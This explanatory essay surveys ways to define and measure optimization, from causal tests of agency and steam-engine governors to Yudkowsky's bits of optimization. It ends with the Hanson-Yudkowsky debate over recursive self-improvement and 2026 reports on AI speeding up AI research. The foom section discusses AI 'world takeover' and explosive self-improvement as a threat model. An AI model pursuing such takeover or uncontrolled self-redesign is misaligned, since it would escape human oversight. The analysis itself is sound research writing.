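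*Natural selection* meets this criterion, though it responds slowly. Snowshoe hares turn white as the days shorten in autumn, which hides them in snow. If the snow stopped coming, each hare would still turn white and would stand out against the bare ground. But if some hares inherited a tendency to stay brown, they would be more likely to survive, and after enough generations most of the population would be brown in winter. If we then fenced out every predator, so that coat colour no longer affected survival, the population's colour would stop adapting to changes in snowfall. The population's winter colour therefore depends on how colour affects survival, even though each hare changes colour in response to day length.

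The ball in the valley comes closer to passing than the rock does. If we reshape the ground so that it slopes down to the right, the ball rolls right. But it responds only to the slope under it. If we dig a much deeper valley on the far side of the ridge, the ball settles in the same place as before, whereas a person who wanted to get as low as possible and knew about the other valley would climb over.

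MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's levels of adaptation, in which creatures adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. A species may take thousands of years to grow warmer fur, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it does afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle. This allows for slow adaptation by natural selection, but it also means that a system may fail a test only because the tester didn't wait long enough.

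### Who did the adapting?

If the thermostat's designers had known that the machine would cool the room, they would have wired the switch the other way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Once training stops, the program generally won't adjust its behaviour if its actions start to have different effects, but the training process would have produced a different program if the actions had had those effects from the start.

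We can distinguish products of optimization from optimizers by running the test with and without the process that created the thing. A bottle cap adapts only if we include the factory, which would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle. That makes the cap a product of optimization, but not an agent. Something that adapts by itself is also an optimizer. A cat is both, and would stop visiting a barn that no longer had mice in it.

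However, it isn't always clear what "by itself" means. A thermostat could have an extra rule that reverses the switch if the room gets colder for ten minutes while the machine is on. It would then handle a swap from heater to air conditioner, even though nobody changed its program after it left the factory. So a fixed program can pass the test for changes it can detect. A comment on the team's online summary, *Discovering Agents*, raises a related objection: people can change their whole way of deciding after a single event, so the line between one trial and the rule that governs all trials is less sharp than it appears in the graphs.

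An objection in the same comment is that a mechanism is a product of our imagination if we can't change it and can observe it only through its effects. This goes too far, because we can often work out what would happen from how a thing is built. For example, we don't need to soak a forest to know that lightning would still strike if the trees were too wet to burn. But for systems we understand poorly, the test is limited by the experiments we can do.

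### Which variables to include

The result also depends on which variables we put in the graph. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If we leave out the readings instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the goal.

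The three graphs don't contradict each other, because all describe a designer who wanted a working thermometer. They differ in which link of the chain is labeled the optimizer. This difference does little harm when we already know who the designer is, but it is more of a problem if we hoped to use the test to identify the optimizer in an unfamiliar system.

Whether a learning program aims for reward can depend on how much detail we use to describe it. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. The critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor aims for high ratings, so neither part aims for reward as such. If we describe the system in less detail, as a single thing that acts and receives rewards, it adapts to whatever brings more reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions,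 but they warn against a mixed one that shows the critic as the only agent and the actor as a fixed mechanism, because it would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

### Control without constancy

To apply this to a living body or a machine, we have to know which effect its behaviour is for. We can't assume it is whatever the system keeps constant. Biologists use the term *homeostasis* for the processes that keep quantities such as body temperature within a certain range, and people often explain it by comparing the body to a machine that holds a quantity at a fixed value. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, Weinberger (2025) argues that this description is wrong even for a classic example of such a machine, the governor on a steam engine.

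James Watt's governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve. Textbooks commonly say this keeps the engine at a constant speed no matter how many looms it drives.

A governor can't return a steam engine to exactly its old speed after the load increases. Suppose ten looms need 50 units of steam power at 100 revolutions per minute, and the valve lets in 5 more units for each revolution per minute that the engine loses. If we add two looms that need 10 more units in total, the engine settles at 98 revolutions per minute. If we add four, it settles at 96. If the engine returned to exactly 100, the governor's arms would return to their old angle and the valve to its old opening, which lets in only enough steam for ten looms.

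According to Weinberger, the governor matches the steam to the load. The speed has to vary a little for this to work. If another motor held the engine at a speed of exactly 100, the arms would stop moving and the steam would no longer follow the load. So fixing a variable from outside can destroy control that depends on that variable changing.

Other machines, such as a car's cruise control, can return to an exact value because they also keep a running total of how far, and for how long, they have been off target. On a hill, the car slows down, the shortfall adds up, and the engine gets more fuel until the car is back at the chosen speed. Weinberger thinks such a system does have a target inside it, because it has to keep track of its distance from that target. The governor has nothing inside it that corresponds to 100 revolutions per minute.

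Matching doesn't require an optimizer either. If we turn up the tap in a bathtub with an open drain from 10 litres a minute to 12, the water rises until the extra pressure pushes out 12 litres a minute. If we widen the drain, the outflow jumps, but the level then falls until the outflow is 12 again. Weinberger shows that the bathtub and the governor have very similar causal graphs, with the water level in place of the engine's speed.

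Wright's question distinguishes a governor from a bathtub. Engineers put governors on engines because governors match steam to load, but nobody installs a bathtub to match the drain to the tap. A governor by itself fails Kenton and colleagues' test, though, because it does not adapt when its actions have different consequences. If someone connects the valve backward, so that it opens as the balls swing outward, a small increase in speed will let in more steam and the engine will race. An engineer has to notice this and reconnect the valve.

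Living bodies vary even more than the governor. Blood pressure and temperature differ between sleep and waking and change with exercise, and insulin can rise before a meal to prepare for the sugar. Some physiologists use *allostasis* to mean regulation that anticipates needs and balances them against each other. On this view, a rise in a runner's blood pressure is appropriate because the muscles need more blood. If long-term stress keeps someone's blood pressure high, a treatment that only lowers it may fail, because the body can respond to the stress in other ways.

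## Does the classification depend on the measure chosen?

To run a causal test, we have to change something and watch how the system responds. Yudkowsky's bits of optimization need only the outcome, a ranking of the possible outcomes and some idea of how likely each one was. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he calculates them as follows:

optimization power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good)

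If the outcomes aren't equally likely, the share is the total probability they would have had without any optimization.

Altair works through two small cases in his introductory *Draft*. The first has eight equally likely states, ranked from worst to best. Reaching the best state scores 3 bits, because only one state in eight is that good. The second-best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. The fourth-best scores 1 bit and the worst scores 0. The second case has three coins, and more heads count as better.

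| Heads | Arrangements at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 8 of 8 | 0 |

Going from no heads to one gains only 0.19 bits, while going from two heads to three gains 2 bits. Altair calls such a gain *relative optimization*.

Taking the logarithm keeps the numbers manageable and lets us add the scores of independent achievements. If someone hits a target that covers a quarter of the possibilities (2 bits) and an unrelated one that covers an eighth (3 bits), they have hit a combined target that covers 1/32 of the possibilities (5 bits). Twenty bits correspond to about one chance in a million, and forty bits to about one in a trillion.

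### Luck, durability and search with the same score

If we throw ten coins and they all land heads, the result scores 10 bits, since only one arrangement in 1,024 is that good. Laying the coins out heads up gives the same score, because the score depends only on the arrangement.

Repeating the process shows whether a high score was an accident. Throws of ten fair coins score about 1.1 bits on average, and the chance of getting all heads twice in a row is about one in a million, while someone who lays the coins out heads up by hand gets 10 bits every time. The number of throws also matters. If a thousand people each throw ten coins, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, and that person may be the only one we hear about.

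Yudkowsky says that a high score is strong evidence of an optimization process, because it would be surprising without one. A reader objected that this depends on what we would expect from an optimizer. If any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer is present, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, because a score measures only how unlikely chance is to produce a result that good, and we also need to know how likely an optimizer is to produce it.

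The score also doesn't measure the work needed to find a result. In the 100-digit world, the best string scores 100 bits whether cumulative search found it in 450 flips or blind drawing found it after about 2¹⁰⁰ tries. As another reader pointed out, the "best" method by this standard is usually to try everything. In his essay *Optimization*, Yudkowsky answers that a measure of intelligence should divide the score by the resources used. Human engineers still can't build a butterfly, but natural selection does badly compared with them on that measure.

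Durable things can score highly too. For example, a rock of 10²⁵ atoms, about a third of a kilogram, could be in a box with a thousand times its volume, and arrangements could count as better if more of the atoms lie within the rock's outline. If we scattered the atoms at random, each would have one chance in a thousand of landing there, which is worth about 10 bits, so the intact rock scores about 10²⁶ bits. By a similar criterion, a half-gram butterfly scores only about 5 × 10²³ bits for being in one piece, because it has far fewer atoms.

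### What would have happened otherwise

For a rock, a baseline that starts from the rock as it was last year is more natural than a random scattering of its atoms. If 99% of such rocks stay whole for a year, one that does so scores 0.014 bits.

But the same argument applies to butterflies. If a meadow had butterflies last summer, finding some this summer is no surprise. If the baseline includes everything we know about the world, nothing is surprising, so everything scores close to zero. To measure what a process contributes, we have to leave that process out of the baseline and keep the rest.

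In the version of the 100-digit world where each correct digit doubles the time a string lasts, for example, someone looking at a random moment typically finds about 67 correct digits. The scores for that string and for the best one depend on which processes the baseline includes.

| What the baseline includes | Score for 67 correct digits | Score for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings that all last equally long | 11.2 bits | 100 bits |
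| Random strings, with better ones lasting longer | 1 bit | 58.5 bits |
| A cumulative search that has finished | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When the baseline includes durability, the string with 67 correct digits scores no more than a typical draw. The best string's score falls from 100 bits to 58.5, so durability accounts for 41.5 bits and something else must account for the rest. The measure can therefore separate durability from search, but only if we already know what the world would be like with durability but without search.

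Altair's craters raise the same issue. Probes gathering in a few places is surprising only if we don't know about the craters under the fog, because we then expect each probe to stay roughly where it lands. For the rocket that carries samples back to Earth, Altair considers several baselines. We could assume that the samples are equally likely to be anywhere in the space around both planets, or allow only outcomes that release the energy in the fuel, or allow only orbits that pass through the launch site with that energy. Getting the samples to Earth would score about 44 bits if the first region were a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, but 0.15 bits if we knew that nine in ten such rockets get home.

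In another *Draft*, Altair tries to deal with systems that improve by themselves. *Counterfactual optimization* is the gain along one trajectory minus the average gain from a range of starting states. Suppose someone takes a remedy for a cold and gains 3 bits of health in a week. If people with colds gain an average of 3 bits in a week anyway, the counterfactual score is zero. The rock also scores zero, because neither it nor the rocks around it gain anything. The result still depends on which starting states we average over.

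A baseline that leaves the process out can be awkward to construct. Yudkowsky's friend, who drives him to the airport through a strange city, looks like a powerful optimizer if the baseline is a driver who turns at random. With ten junctions, three choices at each and only one good route, the friend scores about 16 bits. To construct this baseline, we have to ignore the friend's goal of reaching the airport but keep everything else we know about the car and the roads.

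The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a more general version of this problem. To say what a powerful system achieved, we compare the world that has it with a world that doesn't. Those worlds may differ in many ways, so we have to decide which differences to ignore before we can call an outcome in one "the same" as an outcome in the other. This is easy for coins but much harder for an economy or a government.

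Armstrong also discusses a case in which enlarging the set of possible outcomes inflates the score. A machine has to print a whole number, and smaller numbers are better, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle numbers of up to ten digits, the machine scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, the score doubles to about 66 bits, although the machine still prints 0.

### Orderings chosen afterwards

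So far we have chosen the criterion before seeing the outcome. If we can choose it afterwards, any outcome can get a perfect score. Yudkowsky imagines flipping a coin 30 times and getting a random-looking string of heads and tails. If we rank that exact string above all others, the result scores 30 bits, and we can't rule out that some mind wanted it. We can do the same for the layout of billiard balls after a shot or the pieces of a broken plate. When states vary continuously, the score can even be infinite, because the chance of hitting one exact state is zero.

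Altair's *Draft* on detecting optimization answers by comparing the problem to a puzzle about coins that we already know how to handle. Every sequence of 20 flips is equally likely with a fair coin, yet 20 heads in a row would convince most people that the coin is not fair. Suppose one coin in 10,000 always lands heads. A fair coin gives 20 heads about once in a million tries, so after seeing 20 heads, the odds are about 105 to 1 that we have the trick coin.

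A random-looking sequence could come from a coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence. But there are about a million possible sequences. If one coin in 10,000 is rigged and every sequence is equally likely to be the rigged one, the chance that a coin is rigged for this particular sequence is about one in ten billion. Such a coin is a million times more likely than a fair coin to produce the sequence, but it is also a million times rarer than rigged coins in general. The two factors cancel, so the odds that the coin is rigged remain about one in 10,000.

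To extend this beyond coins, Altair gives simpler explanations a higher starting probability. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and each extra bit in the program halves the starting probability. The binary digits of pi look random, but a short program produces them, so anyone who recognizes them in a sequence of flips will stop believing that the coin is fair.

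Altair expects real optimization processes to have fairly simple orderings. If a process contains a representation of its ordering, that representation must fit inside one part of the system, so it must be much shorter than a full description of the system's state. Natural selection contains no such representation, but a rough statement of its ordering is also short: variants that leave more descendants rank higher.

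A system can rank highly under a simple ordering without being in a simple state. A butterfly ranks highly by a simple criterion, but describing one in full would take an enormous amount of information. A salt crystal is simple in both ways, since it is a regular grid and ranks highly by a simple criterion, low energy. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that under certain circumstances the extremes of an optimization problem are more likely to be simple. This gives some support to treating a simple state as a clue that a system has reached an extreme. But the crystal reached its extreme without any cumulative search, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a stable thing from the product of a search.

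Yudkowsky's test is similar but focuses on prediction. If we send someone a record of what happened, mentioning a goal is worthwhile when it shortens the whole message, including the statement of the goal. For 30 random-looking flips, naming the target string takes 30 bits and saves 30, so we gain nothing. If the same string comes up in the next 30 flips, naming it still takes 30 bits but saves 60. We get the ordering from the first run and test it on the second. The same applies to a search for a random target in the 100-digit world. One run ends at a string that looks like any other, but if a second run from a different start ends there too, the evidence for a search, or at least for an attractor, becomes overwhelming.

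Being able to describe something's behavior in a shorter message is not enough to show that it has a goal. Yudkowsky notes that if a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, without adding that the coin wants to land heads. He thinks talk of optimization helps in cases like Kasparov's chess game, where we can predict the outcome but not the moves.

We can sometimes recognize optimization without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables carry large currents and turn out to be flexible, high-temperature superconductors. We don't know what the electricity is for, but the cables are extraordinarily good at carrying it. "Carries current with little loss" is a short criterion that engineers used long before anyone saw these cables, so it was not invented to fit them.

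### Codes and utilities

The AI researcher John Wentworth uses description length differently in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), where optimizing a system means making its state shorter to describe in a particular code. Morse code gives the common letter E a single dot and the rarer Q four symbols. Similarly, we can choose a code that gives short descriptions to the states we want.

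Suppose a code uses 1 bit for a finished house, 2 bits for a half-built one, and 3 bits each for a pile of lumber and a pile of ashes. A builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description from 3 bits to 1. Such a code corresponds to a probability model in which each extra bit halves the probability, so the house has probability 1/2 and the ashes 1/8. The builder is making the world look more like a sample from this model. When outcomes are uncertain, Wentworth splits the average description length into two parts: how unpredictable the outcome is, and how far the actual probabilities are from the model's.

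The classification depends mostly on the choice of code. If we choose a code that gives the ashes the shortest description, an arsonist counts as the optimizer. Wentworth doesn't offer the idea as a way to discover goals, and it doesn't stop us from choosing a code to fit whatever happened. Altair's measure of simplicity is less flexible because it uses a general-purpose programming language fixed in advance, though the choice of language still affects the result somewhat.

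Wentworth proves that shortening the average description is equivalent to maximizing expected *utility*, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. In the example, the house has a utility of 2, the half-built house 1, and the lumber and ashes 0. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that this makes the number of bits saved a poor measure of optimization power. Utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying them all by ten leaves every choice the same, but turning the lumber into a house would then save 20 bits instead of 2.

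Still, there is a good reason to want utilities. Yudkowsky's score uses only the ranking, so the second-best of three equally likely outcomes always scores 0.58 bits. It seems that outcome should score more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries replacing the share of outcomes with a share of utility, measured upward from the worst outcome. This doesn't solve the problem, because the worst outcome adds nothing to the total and the second-best of three therefore always scores 0 bits.

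The essay itself rejects the formula for a different reason, which is that we can change the scores by adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening. (It says this can make the scores as low as we like. By its own definition, though, they approach Yudkowsky's scores, so the second-best of three goes from 0 up to 0.58 bits.)

The same researchers later listed six conditions that a measure based on utility should meet. For example, the score should not depend on the unit of utility, it should rise whenever expected utility rises, and the score for a gamble should be the average of the scores for its outcomes. They proved that any measure that meets all six is expected utility with a particular choice of unit and zero point. Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about averages and measuring how much the default probabilities must change to get a result at least as good. On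 this measure, raising a coin's chance of heads from 50% to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and making heads certain scores infinitely many bits.

### Gambles and deadlines

Armstrong showed why a ranking is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a system has an even chance of reaching the best or the fourth-best of the eight states. Its average score is 2 bits, the same as for reaching the second-best for certain. But if the best state is worth ten trillion and the others are worth less than ten, the gamble is far better than the second-best state. If the second-best is also worth almost ten trillion, the gamble is about half as good as the second-best state. The ranking and the scores are the same in both cases.

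*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) develops this into a general criticism of measures that use only a ranking. We can compare two gambles by ranking alone if one is at least as likely as the other to reach or exceed any given level. Otherwise we need to know how much better one state is than another. Averaging the bits gives an answer, but it treats a 3-bit outcome as three times as valuable as a 1-bit outcome, which the ranking doesn't support.

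The essay also notes that even when nothing is uncertain, the score depends on when we measure it. For example, a farmer who sows grain instead of eating it is worse off in spring and better off in autumn. We could count the best moment, the worst moment or the final state. We could also require every state to be at least as good as the last, but that would exclude the farmer. The essay concludes that the purely ordinal concept may not be very useful if we need numerical values to compare optimizers.

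Altair would judge the farmer by the final state, since the earlier states matter for where they led. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he also argues that only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between actions with uncertain results. Neither gradient descent nor natural selection makes such choices. This seems right about what a process needs in order to run, but it is less helpful to an observer who wants to know which of two unreliable processes is the stronger optimizer. A ranking of states is enough to tell whether a system has improved, but often not whether it optimizes more than another.

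### How much is up to the observer

One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that if optimization is measured by surprise, then nothing is an optimizer to someone who knows everything. Another replied that the score is only a measure, like an object's length, and that optimization itself is a system's movement up an ordering. This reply defends the definition, but the score, unlike length, still depends on what the observer knows. Two people with the same tape measure will agree on a table's length even if one of them knew it beforehand, but their optimization scores for a rocket may differ by more than 40 bits.

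A third reader imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first earns a vastly higher score. Getting a taco is also easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The score therefore depends on a person's surroundings as well as the person, and Armstrong accepts that a foolish king can outscore a brilliant peasant. He thinks this is the right result if we want to measure how much power something has, rather than how much it would have elsewhere.

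Yudkowsky says that whether to describe something in terms of goals depends partly on who is describing it. A mind that could follow every neuron might predict a person's behaviour the way we predict a clock's, without mentioning goals. But it would also predict that a commuter who takes the bridge would switch to the tunnel if the bridge became slower, which is a fact about the commuter whether or not anyone needs the word "optimizer" to state it.

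The same goes for the ten coins. Someone either threw them or laid them out before anyone chose a measure. Two other facts about the system are whether a second run would end in the same place and whether earlier successes affected later attempts. The three categories are based on these facts. The facts also limit which orderings we can use, because an ordering invented to fit one outcome will usually fail on the next.

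Bits of optimization are measured relative to a set of states, an ordering and a baseline, and anyone who uses the same three will get the same number. Speed is also relative but objective, since a train passenger may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat. The observer chooses the baseline, and that choice affects which process the optimization is attributed to.

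The ball in the valley gets a high score if the baseline leaves out the slope and almost none if the baseline includes it. People who choose different baselines can still agree completely about where the ball will go and why.

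## Does a new kind of optimizer break earlier trends?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much we can learn about advanced AI from the history of life and of the economy. A forecaster who had seen only stars and planets would not have predicted butterflies, because the first replicator started a process unlike anything before it. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself would be a similar break, and that growth curves fitted to human history would fail for the same reason. He brought optimization into the debate to explain which changes are fundamental enough to end a trend.

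*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky counted only two successful "world takeovers" before such an AI, one that began with the first replicator and one by human brains. He left out farming and industry, which Hanson considered the best guide to what might come next.

### Machinery that its products barely changed

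Yudkowsky separates the things a process optimizes from the machinery that does the optimizing. Before humans, evolution optimized dinosaurs, butterflies and cats. Its machinery was the cycle of mutation, recombination and selection, which is much simpler than the anatomy of a cat.

Genes have rarely changed how natural selection works, even though selection constantly changes genes. Yudkowsky lists cells, DNA and sexual recombination as exceptions, and notes that biologists organise the history of life around such events. He doesn't find them very impressive as engineering. He thinks a good programmer would come up with mixing genes from two parents in the first ten minutes of working on the design.

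Human brains design things much faster than natural selection does. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. But people have not redesigned the brain. Yudkowsky grants that writing and science shaped history and improved how we use our brains, but he considers their effect on the brain itself shallow. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, couldn't rewrite their own brain to follow it. Chimpanzees wouldn't get far in science if we told them to test their ideas by experiment, which suggests that the brain contributes far more to science than the advice does.

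Products can still accumulate faster and faster while the machinery that produces them stays the same, because each invention makes others possible. Yudkowsky compares this to a search that jumps from island to island on legs that never change.

Yudkowsky argues that how fast an optimizer produces improvements depends on how good it is, and that until now this ability has stayed almost constant for long periods. An AI that could rewrite its own design would feed its improvements back into its ability, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, so a curve from the earlier periods would not apply to it. Some things would remain fixed, such as the laws of physics, but they don't do any of the optimizing.

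Yudkowsky does not expect every AI that can rewrite itself to take off. A weak one would achieve nothing, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. One objection is that even a capable AI might need exponentially more work for each further step. He replies that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and each step toward human intelligence does not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last. He admits that all of this is reasoning by analogy, which can support only qualitative predictions at best.

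### Hanson's replies

Hanson objected first to the method. We can invent any number of abstractions and sort history by them afterwards, he argued, so we should test which ones are useful on cases we know well before extending them to cases we know little about. The distinction between optimizing machinery and its products had not passed such a test. Economists, by contrast, have applied their ideas about growth, investment and the spread of innovations to many industries and countries, and have often found out when they were wrong.

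Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years or so once they farmed, and about every 15 years after industry took over. Growth sped up roughly 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another jump of that size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought machine intelligence might well cause one.

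These figures weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because neither jump involved a redesign of the brain. If growth can speed up 280-fold without a change in the main optimizing machinery, then such changes aren't the only thing that breaks trends. Yudkowsky could reply that writing and science changed the machinery a little, but they can't explain the jump to farming, which came before both. But two jumps are very little evidence about the size of a third, and the estimates for hunters are necessarily rough.

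Hanson also described self-improvement in economic terms. One type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other, and tools can form loops in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. Short, strong loops can produce a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in history have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to push a set of tools through such a storm. It would keep its best improvements to itself until it could enter most industries at once and dominate them. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why anyone should require less evidence for a self-improving AI.

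The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with video conferencing and hypertext. They understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, and they used their tools to improve those tools. Yet they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

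Yudkowsky argued that a competitor's output has to quickly become an input to its own work, a property he called "recursivity". This is a reasonable answer to the Engelbart case. If better software speeds up a tenth of a designer's work tenfold, but the designer's brain still does the rest at the same speed, the designer finishes only about 10% sooner. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure what recursivity meant and didn't see why AIs would build on their earlier successes more than human teams with tools do.

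Hanson's most important point is that the benefits of major advances have become more widely shared. Early on, our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry later spread much more evenly. Hanson attributes this mainly to information becoming easier to copy. People copied their neighbours' crops and machines, and shared standards helped them do so. If AI improvements spread in the same way, the whole world economy might speed up without any single AI taking it over.

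### What the growth curve depends on

A simple equation shows what the dispute over speed turns on. Let *I* be the ability of an AI to improve AI, and suppose that

dI/dt = cI^k

The left side is how fast ability rises. The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *k* determines how strongly current ability affects further progress. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 per year. These numbers don't describe any real system.

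If *k* is 0.5, ability after *t* years is (1 + 0.05*t*)², which reaches 4 after 20 years. If *k* is 1, growth is exponential, and ability reaches about 7.4 in the same time. If *k* is 1.5, ability is 1/(1 − 0.05*t*)², which reaches 4 after 10 years, 16 after 15 and 400 after 19. At 20 years the formula divides by zero. No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so the equation must fail before then, but something drastic would happen first.

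All three curves look much the same at first. After five years, ability is 1.56, 1.65 or 1.78. Telling the curves apart at that point would require an accurate scale for ability and a good idea of what else had changed.

Yudkowsky's distinction only partly determines *k*. We can write the speed of progress as the product of two factors. One is the ability of the improver. The other is the effect of past improvements on later ones, which we can write as the level already reached raised to the power *m*. *m* is positive if past improvements make later ones easier, and negative if the easy ones come first and leave harder ones behind. If the improver never changes, only the second factor varies. If the improver improves itself, both factors vary, and *k* equals 1 + *m*.

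| Effect of past improvements on later ones | *m* | Level after 20 years if the improver stays the same | Level after 20 years if it improves itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later ones get harder | −0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| No effect | 0 | 3 | 7.4 |
| Later ones get easier | 0.5 | 4 | No limit |

Self-improvement speeds up growth in every row, as Yudkowsky says it should, but in the top row growth is only somewhat faster and still slow. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on *m*, which describes how hard it is to find better designs. We can't learn *m* by classifying something as an optimizer, just as knowing that a search is cumulative isn't enough to tell whether its landscape has a path to the top.

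Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution is about *m*. If constant selection pressure produced steady progress, *m* was about zero over that range, which would put a self-improving system in the middle row, with exponential growth. But calling the progress steady requires a scale on which every step toward human intelligence is the same size, and nobody has one. The designs that selection could reach by small mutations may also differ from the ones an AI researcher can reach.

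Later in the debate, Yudkowsky predicted that a system improving itself would either fizzle out or explode, because anything in between would need an unlikely balance. This equation doesn't support that prediction, because growth continues indefinitely without exploding for every value of *k* up to 1 and explodes only for values above 1. Growth would fizzle out only if something else were added, such as a limit on how good designs can get. Still, an exponent could change along the way, so a real system might improve slowly for years and then speed up.

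By 2013 Yudkowsky had made this the central issue. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the paper that closes the book of the debate, is about *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, or how much additional thinking power we get by using thinking power to produce better minds or more and faster hardware. It considers evidence from human evolution, the growth of computing power and chess programs. Yudkowsky proposed that both sides write down their return curves, so that each could say which curves history had already ruled out. This largely answers Hanson's objection about method, since a return curve can be checked against the past.

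### Measurements from 2026

AI systems now do some AI research that can be measured, whereas in 2008 they did none. This still falls short of the case Yudkowsky described, because people choose most of what the systems work on. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop where experts considered two views of AI research by AI. Some observers think full automation is coming and may accelerate progress rapidly, while others see only a mundane extension of existing software.

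The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and published its report on November 5. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on a combined benchmark index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress in one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not the cause.

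METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index covers easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

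In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers little weight, but they could be consistent with a doubling overall. If AI made 55% of the steps in a research project twelve times as fast and left the others alone, the project would take about half as long. Even if AI made those steps instantaneous, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast as it originally did unless the other 45% also sped up.

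OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows how uneven the steps are. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to the work. This looks like Engelbart's situation with much better tools, although the share of the work they can take over is growing fast.

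Google DeepMind's October safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), favours Hanson's side. It found that AI was automating parts of AI research and development but had not significantly accelerated the whole path to a new model. According to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, AI wrote over 75% of DeepMind's production code, but only 11.9% of code changes in September involved very little human input. Agents could run experiments and test hypotheses, but people set the goals and decided which ideas to build on. Decrypt reported in October that DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

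In November the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take the opposite view. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also credited investments and bets from six or seven months earlier, and Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that he gave no details of the method. His remarks are weaker evidence than the report because they don't include a measurement.

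The two accounts may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu was talking about four models, three of them newer than Argon, and research may have sped up since Argon. He may also have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely. OpenAI applies the term to any process in which AI accelerates the development of later AI, whereas The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and builds its successor without human help. Google could easily be using AI to speed up its research without being close to a system like that.

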